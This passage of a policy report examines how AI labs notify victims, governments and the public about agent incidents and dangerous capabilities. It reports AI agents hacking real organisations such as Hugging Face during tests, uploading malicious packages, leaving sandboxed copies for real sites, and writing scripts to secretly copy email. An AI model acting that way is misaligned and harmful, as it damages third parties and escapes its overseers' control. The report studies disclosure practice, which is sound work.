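| Government | No promise about incidents | Will report what the law requires, and anything else if "advisable" |
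| The affected party | No promise | Notice "where appropriate", under a protocol in preparation |
| The public | "Will publish" Risk Reports every three to six months, and "may" announce a serious breach of the policy | Publishes its assessments when a model launches |

Anthropic usually informs its board after the decision on a Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the exception. When a decision rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, Anthropic needs approval from both the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint some of the directors. The trust can also ask for an external review of any Risk Report.

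These promises cover risk assessments, and an incident can easily fall outside them. If an agent enters somebody's server without any breach of Anthropic's policy, the policy doesn't require the company to tell the owner or an agency. Anthropic says it handles legal duties in separate documents. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, listed "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" among its commitments. The governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include this. The company may well have such procedures, but outsiders can't hold it to them under this policy.

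Anthropic makes one firm promise about capability findings. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so it gets more time if it is slow to decide.

In the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with the government if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A less capable model that sent false tips to the police would not meet this condition. xAI's framework of August 2025 listed notifying law enforcement among its responses to an imminent threat of serious harm. Meta's 2025 framework focused more on access. The company would stop developing a model at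 its highest level of risk and restrict access to a small number of experts. This protects the model from theft, but it also means fewer people could report a problem with it.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on all of them, giving quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

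The governance criteria matter most here because they cover decision-making, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, although a combination of the companies' best practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. An agency cannot tell from such a framework whether it would be told about an incident, or whom to contact if it were not.

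The scores measure what companies write down and depend partly on judgment. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to keep some discretion while the science is so uncertain. Their study predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. A good score also doesn't guarantee prompt notice, since Anthropic scored highest of the twelve and its models' intrusions into outside organisations still went unnoticed for months.

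### Who inside the company may know

Laboratories also limit what their own staff can see, because any employee could leak a secret or lose a laptop. Anthropic (2026) lists plans dating from October 2024 for several levels of clearance, with compartments that would limit the damage from an attack or a disloyal insider. Until July 2026, company policy was to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The company now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to spread widely in a growing company.

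This is a reasonable precaution, but it weakens a safeguard that Anthropic relies on. The company expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important. Suppose the missing paragraph concerns a flaw in a test for deceptive behaviour. If the specialist who would recognise the flaw isn't among the 200, nobody may object. Anthropic could reduce this risk by choosing readers for expertise and independence as well as seniority.

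Directors learn what happens in the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee, which in one respect puts them in a weaker position than most staff. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. That was a product launch rather than an incident, but a board could presumably miss a failed test in the same way. Toner was among the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, so she is not a neutral witness.

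As far as the published account shows, need-to-know rules don't explain what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The on-call staff knew about the message board, and apparently nothing forbade them to mention it. If that is right, the company lacked a rule requiring someone to pass the news upwards, and wider clearances would have done little to help.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In an earlier case at OpenAI, news of a security breach did reach the executives, who told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The executives told the staff at a company meeting in April 2023. Cade Metz reported the incident in *The New York Times* in July 2024, citing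 two people familiar with it. The executives reasoned that the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Several hundred people must have known, and the secret lasted for about fifteen months. It was a shallow secret by headcount, but nearly all of those people worked for OpenAI or sat on its board, so Pozen's point about variety applies. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they did not tell the FBI, which is much better placed than a software company to find out whether the hacker had ties to a foreign government.

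Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the intrusion arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. The company said his security concerns were not the reason, but he disputes this. Either way, other employees could easily have concluded that writing to the board was risky.

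### Incentives to speak or keep quiet

When a company can decide for itself what is advisable or appropriate, its interests are likely to influence the decision. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, an opinion piece from the advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) complains that developers largely determine how to disclose incidents and what information reaches officials. Some legal duties existed by then, but they depended on the developer's account of what had happened.

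Fear of lawsuits is one reason for caution, since a victim can use a frank admission in court. That fear may also affect how a company investigates. OpenAI's outside experts on the break-in, including CrowdStrike, formally assisted the company's lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way because American law can then protect some of their work from disclosure, though judges sometimes refuse that protection. OpenAI still published its main findings in a long technical report.

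Competition makes reporting a problem riskier for a laboratory, because the report may lead to a pause. OpenAI said its own response involved significant cost and delays to frontier research. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of computing power. A laboratory that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than a careless rival, and may look worse as a result. However, one company's disclosure can encourage others. Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Admitting an incident is presumably much easier after another company has done so.

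A planned share offering gives a laboratory reasons both to hide an incident and to disclose it. Bad news before the sale could lower the price, and many employees own shares, so the people who know about an incident may lose money if others hear of it. But securities law makes it dangerous to sell shares while hiding a material risk from the buyers. Reputation also gives reasons for both, because silence protects it only while nobody else can reveal the incident, and an affected company has its own logs. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A laboratory has much more to gain from silence when the victim has noticed nothing, as with the organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

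### Protected routes for employees

An employee who thinks a manager is withholding an incident can sometimes report it to someone else. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also be able to send it to a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It must tell the board promptly about a report only if it has substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. The board learns of other reports in quarterly updates, so a well-founded concern that investigators wrongly dismiss might take three months to reach a director. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revision that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether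 something might be a violation.

Contracts can also keep people silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not comply. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public.

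Internal reporting helps only if somebody acts on the report. OpenAI ignored employees who warned about its security, according to the headline of a *New York Times* article that the AI Incident Database includes in its coverage of the Hugging Face case.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also gives some employees a legal route for reporting concerns. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has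 broken the Act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports that accuse them.

The threshold for danger is high, because the Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw agents passing notes in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that the notes posed such a danger. An employee can more easily claim protection for reporting a breach of the Act, such as a company concealing an incident that it has to report. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality to the government or to a supervisor, but an alarming discovery about a model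 may not involve anything illegal. The frontier Act also does not protect disclosures to journalists or victims, so an employee who phones the owner of a hacked server is not protected by it, even though the owner could use the news at once.

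## Who was told, and when, in the incidents of 2026

In most of the 2026 incidents for which companies and officials have given dates, developers took weeks or months to discover that their agents had got into outside systems, then told the affected party within days. Several dates are missing, including some in cases where a company may have known for a long time.

The table lists the cases by event date, where there is one. All dates are in 2026 unless marked. The table has no column for legislators because there is no known date on which they were told in any of these cases.

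| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected party heard | Government heard | Public heard, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September, Anthropic |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic was still trying to reach one on 30 July | Unknown | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, a press report and then Google |
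| Anthropic: visa applications | One in May, 19 in August (2025 or 2026) | Late September | 8 or 9 October | 9 October (White House) | 9 October, Anthropic and the press |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July, Hugging Face, without a culprit; 21 July, OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (police), 9 October (White House) | 9 October, the police and Anthropic |
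| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late September, OpenAI |
| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unknown | Epoch AI noticed by itself | Unknown | By 16 November, both organisations |
| OpenAI: email-copying scripts | Some weeks before 18 November | Unknown | The scripts never ran | Unknown | 18 November, OpenAI |
| OpenAI: four further incidents | Unknown | Months later, for at least two | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 October, OpenAI |
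| Meta: real systems hacked in tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within weeks of 21 July, Meta |

### Hugging Face knew first

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Its response began with an alert on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack was not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in.

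On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, though it didn't know whose they were. It had ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It may have needed that model because, according to The Record, safety filters got in the way when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with frontier models. A developer that knew its own agents were responsible could have offered to help with the analysis.

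The next contact between the two companies came on 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this message to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's written report came out three weeks after the talk and gives the 17th, so that date is probably correct.

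On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably the attackers, and told Hugging Face. The companies were able to find the connection by comparing records because OpenAI had got in touch before it understood what it had found, which is a good argument for sending a rough first warning.

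Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put the delay at roughly ten days. By OpenAI's dates it was nine days from the start of the attack, eight of which passed before the alert. OpenAI says nothing on 19 July pointed to Hugging Face. That is fair for 19 July, but Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by autonomous agents three days earlier. OpenAI was running hacking tests with autonomous agents at the time, and some of its staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had searched its own records on 17 July, Hugging Face might have had its answer up to three days sooner.

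The public heard a day after Hugging Face did. OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies were working together to address a security incident, and promised a technical report in the coming weeks. The Record noted that OpenAI did not say what data the agents had accessed, how long they had access before anyone noticed, or which software had the flaw. The last omission is the easiest to defend, since naming the software might have pointed attackers to it. OpenAI also published before it had finished containing the problem. It reported that the workloads using that family of models were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

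Hugging Face also had to revise its own account, as Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In its notice of 16 July, the company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still assessing the effect on customers and partners. A reconstruction on 27 July added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the stated duration of the attack. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had said about the involvement of other organisations. Dubach thinks the first notice was as certain as the evidence allowed at the time, which seems right. Waiting until the account needed no corrections would have delayed telling customers by at least two weeks.

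OpenAI's agents also used other people's accounts. From 9 to 13 July they kept stolen credentials and attack code in a user's account on a platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They broke into a customer's software running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to launch part of the attack. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and passed them to other agents. As early as 26 May, agents in unrelated work had used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, where one agent then built a small relay to the web. It is unknown when each account holder learned of this. Account holders are easy to overlook because the companies whose services they use will normally hear first.

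OpenAI's 37-page technical report of 26 August also covers the earlier warning signs. But OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of the missed signals in May and June and of the days in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible.

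### Three organisations that had noticed nothing, then a fourth

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its old tests, starting two days later, on Thursday 23 July. The same day, staff found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and they stopped all hacking tests. By Friday they had identified three intrusions. On Monday 27 July they notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Anthropic published its account on Thursday 30 July.

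At that point Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations, so "notified" may mean only that a message was sent. The two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic left out the names to protect the organisations, so the third could have read about its own break-in without recognising it.

The organisations had a lot to check. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one company's application it could enter.

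Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. PyPI's own defences removed the package. Anthropic told PyPI, but did not say in its July post whether the owners of the other 14 systems were told. In September Anthropic wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", which may or may not include those owners.

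The September post disclosed the fourth intrusion, which happened in January. Anthropic had found it in August, at least six months later, when any access logs kept for only 90 days would have been gone.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had not really acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they took real companies for part of a simulation. In September it described their reasoning as biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. Staff had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Unlike the July post, the September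 post mentioned that Opus 4.7 had deleted records.

Anthropic said that it should have avoided such strong claims about what its models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. As a result, for six weeks, customers and officials deciding how far to trust these models had a more reassuring explanation than the evidence supported. When Anthropic later rebuilt the test as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic could have told the victims just as quickly while leaving the cause open, because they did not need to know why the model had entered their systems in order to change their passwords.

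### When Anthropic told the government about the visa applications

Anthropic found the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip in a later stage of the same review. It had looked first for intrusions as serious as those of July, and then for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways. This order was sensible, but it meant that the affected agencies waited while staff searched for something worse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that the company had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but gives no dates for either.

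Accounts differ on when the government first heard. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), published by the partisan website PJ Media, says that Anthropic contacted officials on Thursday, 8 October. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in a statement on Friday, 9 October, "Earlier today, Anthropic contacted the SI Force". The statement, quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, adds that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

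The Force's own account of when it was told is more reliable than PJ Media's, so 9 October is the best date for when the White House learned of the incidents. PJ Media may still be right that other officials, perhaps at the State Department, heard a day earlier, but no first-hand statement confirms it. Either way, the White House heard on the day Anthropic published its report and could hardly have influenced what it said, so Anthropic informed the White House rather than consulted it. The Force replied that notifying affected parties was not optional for companies.

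The dates of the applications are also uncertain. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, says a model sent 19 in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which lists *The Washington Post* and Anthropic as its sources, also dates the single application to May 2026 but puts the 19 in August 2026. No first-hand source settles which year is correct. The department heard about the 19 applications between five and ten weeks later if they were sent in 2026, or more than 13 months later if they were sent in 2025.

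Anthropic had left out the organisations' names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but two came out almost immediately. The Philadelphia police issued a press release on the morning of 9 October. According to NDTV Profit, *The New York Times* reported the visa applications, and a State Department spokesman confirmed them. This probably did little damage, since anyone can see that a public form accepts submissions. Names would be more sensitive in the cases where Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server.

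The police heard on 7 October and met the company the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic told them that it had ended the automated testing process responsible and added a further check for future tests. It also said that Claude seemed to have been producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone. This may well be true, but the police had complained about weak safeguards and the delay, and the model's motive doesn't address either complaint. Anthropic has since also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

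### Where the time went

Five of the cases have enough dates to divide the delay. The ranges appear where only the month, or part of it, is known.

| Case | Days from event to notice | Before the developer found it | After the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three organisations | 88 to 117 | 85 to 114 | 3 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 81 | 72 | 9 |
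| Anthropic: visa application of May | 130 to 161 | 113 to 152 | 8 to 18 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 84 | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 |

Detection accounted for the largest share of the delay in every row. For the earliest of Anthropic's three organisations, it accounted for at least 96%. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was waiting only to learn who had done it, but the other affected parties apparently didn't know that anything had happened.

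Companies have rarely given enough dates to show how much of the time after detection they spent understanding the incident and how much they spent deciding what to do. OpenAI took about a day to link the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face the same day, so it spent nearly all of that time on understanding. At Anthropic in July, staff took a day to get from the first suspicious transcripts to the three intrusions, but then three days, including a weekend, to notify the victims. A phone call could help an organisation whose passwords have leaked, even on a Friday evening.

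The police waited nine days after discovery to find out, three times as long as the three organisations had. By then Anthropic had several kinds of case to sort out, involving federal, state and local agencies, and it thought them much less serious. Both are understandable reasons for taking longer over the report, but they are weaker reasons for not telling the police sooner, since the tip was a single event with a known date and recipient.

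The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, is harder to judge. An incident involving an AI agent and Medicare's online portal took place on 18 June. The developer learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the developer learned of it on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the government, close to the nine days in Philadelphia. If it learned on 1 August, it took 40 days, almost as long as it had taken to discover the incident. In that case, a deadline for reporting after discovery could have cut the total delay nearly in half, far more than in Philadelphia.

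### Where a company may have chosen silence

A company can keep something secret only if someone there knows about it. By this test, Anthropic kept the police tip secret from the police for nine days and from the public for 11. Before 28 September, the tip went unreported because nobody had looked. The four intrusions also went unreported because nobody had looked, as did the visa applications, unless someone at Anthropic noticed them and said nothing. OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in itself and hid it.

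Google's silence looks more like a choice. The incident involving its Gemini model happened in May, and Google confirmed it in September, after a press report. If the company knew in May, it kept quiet for at least three months and spoke only when it had to. If it found out in September, perhaps from the reporters, it hid nothing. It is not known when Google found out, so secrecy is plausible but unproven.

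OpenAI's contacts with US government websites raise the same difficulty. CBS News published *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* in late September, and the Associated Press placed the activity in the summer. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says the sites included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also says that the research organisation Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's site by agents thought to be OpenAI's. People outside the company therefore knew part of the story. It is unknown when OpenAI found out, or whether it told the agencies before the public.

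Companies choose to withhold details, often openly. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, but describes the one that carried out most of the attack only as an internal research model. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend. It found that 92% of the details it considers core to an agent's set-up, such as the model version and instructions, were not fully revealed. The reports gave the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents, and a full account of the root cause for 24%, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

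Manifold has a commercial interest in making disclosure look inadequate, and a developer could reasonably withhold some of these details. A disclosure may also omit the root cause because nobody knows it. Anthropic, for example, could not identify one for Mythos 5's biased reasoning even after investigating the model's training. But a developer knows the model and version from the start, and other users of the same model could act on that information.

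### Disclosures in the autumn

By 16 October, after the White House had said that notice was not optional, OpenAI had disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. This delay suggests that slow detection was not limited to Anthropic or to minor incidents.

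On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an event from a few weeks earlier. After its context (its working memory of the conversation) was reset, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them or sent any email, so this was closer to a near-miss than an incident. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injection, and its admission that it was uncertain. This is a better way to publish an early explanation than Anthropic's in July. The short delay is also encouraging, although there was no outside victim to find and one case can't establish a trend.

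In at least one case, a company other than the model's developer was running the agents. On 20 October about 40 agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a research company, began probing the website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress and maintains the FrontierMath test. To see what the agents would do with an impossible task, Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. It had not told them to attack anyone. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, relaying a report from the security news site BleepingComputer, says that they searched for administrators' credentials and impersonated staff. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and got back to the real one.

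Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours, it counted 487 messages, plus 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. The affected party therefore knew about the incident almost at once, without waiting for a notice, and learned some of it from the agents themselves. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. It is unknown whether or when Google heard about the incident before the reports came out. A rule requiring the model's developer to give notice would not have helped much here, because the people who could stop the agents worked for somebody else.

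### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

All these cases became public, so they cannot show how often companies find an incident and never tell anyone, or how long such secrets last. Manifold found a median of 70 days from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure, and Hal Lonas, technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this "might as well be two years". Manifold's figures also cover only public incidents, so the true median is probably longer.

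One reason is the cut-off date. The ledger covers incidents up to September and stood at 59 cases on 30 October, so it includes late-summer incidents only if they were disclosed quickly. An incident from 1 September, for example, had to be disclosed within 59 days. Suppose there were 20 more incidents that will take more than 70 days to be disclosed or never will be. The median would then be the 40th shortest delay instead of the 30th, so it would be at least 70 days and very likely longer.

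Which cases are known also depends heavily on who looked. Anthropic accounts for four of the 12 rows in the table of cases, but it also widened its search, reviewed 9.2 million transcripts more closely, and found no other intrusions as serious as its first four. Even that search did not cover everything, since the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. A developer with no row may have had no incidents or may never have searched, so counting rows would make the companies that search least look safest.

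The known cases probably also overrepresent incidents with an alert victim or an inquisitive reporter. Hugging Face and Epoch AI had seen the agents for themselves, and Google spoke after a press report. If an agent copies a few files from a small firm that keeps poor records, nobody outside the laboratory is likely to find out.

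## Telling selected people about a dangerous capability before release

When an agent breaks into a server, the laboratory can find out who owns the server and tell them. There is no such obvious recipient when a model turns out to be very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, because almost any organisation could be a future victim. The people who can repair the weaknesses need to know about the capability before attackers do, but a laboratory that tells all of them will probably tell some attackers too, so it has to choose whom to tell.

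### How security researchers disclose a flaw

Security researchers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades. Their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, explained to the US Senate. He worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle such reports. The process runs roughly as follows:

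1. A finder, often an outside researcher, discovers a flaw in a product.
2. The finder privately tells the vendor that makes the product, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report on.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor develops and tests a repair while everyone who knows keeps quiet. This is the embargo.
5. On an agreed date, the vendor publishes the repair and a warning.
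6. Users install the repair. The process ends only when most of them have done so.

Manion considers coordinating the disclosure of a software flaw largely a solved problem when there is one finder and one vendor, but much harder when the flaw is in a component that many companies use. The makers of the component should hear first, then the companies that build it into their products, and occasionally the largest service providers and the bodies that protect critical infrastructure. Each addition makes a leak more likely, so Manion recommends shorter embargoes when more organisations know. Coordinators sometimes deliberately delay telling a vendor that publishes repairs as soon as they are ready, because early publication would expose other vendors' customers.

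### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of modern processors that let one program read another's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers at Google and elsewhere discovered them independently, and the processor makers learned of them in June 2017. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, Google's Project Zero team normally gives vendors 90 days before disclosing a flaw, but this time it consulted the affected companies and set a much longer embargo, until 9 January 2018. Outside experts then noticed operating system makers preparing fixes and worked out why, so the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January instead.

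Congress asked who had been told before publication. Seven companies, including Intel, Google and Microsoft, told a House committee that they had not notified CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's own computer emergency team, beforehand. US-CERT learned from the public announcement. Two senators had also written to 12 organisations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018), the official record of the hearing that followed. At that hearing, committee chairman John Thune said that only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk. Senator Bill Nelson complained that customers in China had heard months before the US government did, according to Bay News 9 (2018).

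The companies replied that they had followed standard practice. Manion mostly agreed and called the process reasonably successful, but thought it went too far to prevent a leak. Many organisations were surprised and had to work hard to find out what the flaws meant for them. Some fixes also caused serious problems, partly because their makers had too little time. One early Windows update accidentally let any user take full control of the computer.

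The companies had a decent reason not to tell governments, which are their customers and regulators and may want to use a flaw for spying. It is also hard to decide which governments to tell. Microsoft already had a programme that gave selected governments five days' notice of flaws. With disclosure planned for 9 January, those governments would have been told on 4 January, a day after the news came out.

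The fear that government responders would leak has less support. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no leak by US-CERT or its sister teams, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately. Even ten leaks in 20,000 cases would be a rate of one in 2,000. Most of those cases were presumably smaller than Meltdown and Spectre, so that rate probably understates the risk of a leak in a case like this. But public hints about the two vulnerabilities had started to appear in November 2017 without the government's involvement.

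### Who heard about Mythos Preview, and who could use it

By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Each affected product had a vendor or maintainer, so the ordinary disclosure process applied. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three flaws that maintainers had already repaired, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone can later check that the two match, so Anthropic could prove what it had known without helping attackers.

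It also had to disclose that the model could find many more such flaws. No vendor can repair that ability, and an embargo on it has no natural end, since other companies will build similar models sooner or later. Anthropic announced the capability on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Some recipients only heard about the model, while others could use it to search their own systems:

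| Recipient | First known briefing | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 first partners | By 7 April | Many of them several weeks before 7 April |
| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Before 7 April | By 21 April, reportedly |
| CISA | Before 7 April | Around the second week of June |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Unknown | By 19 April |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | By 19 April |
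| Chief executives of five large US banks | 7 April | Unknown |
| European Commission | By 17 April | Unknown |
| House Homeland Security Committee | 23 April (staff), 13 May (members) | Demonstration only |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Unknown | June at the earliest |

Anthropic chose the first partners. It named 11, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and described more than 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. The NSA was one of the unnamed partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Yet the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models.

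Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department before the launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still could not use the model two weeks after the launch. It is unclear who decided this. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the White House's national cyber director was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA got full access about nine weeks after the launch, but without clear guidance on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

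CISA was better off than US-CERT had been in 2018, because it knew about the danger. But banks and power companies ask CISA which weaknesses to repair first, and for two months it had to answer without being able to test anything itself.

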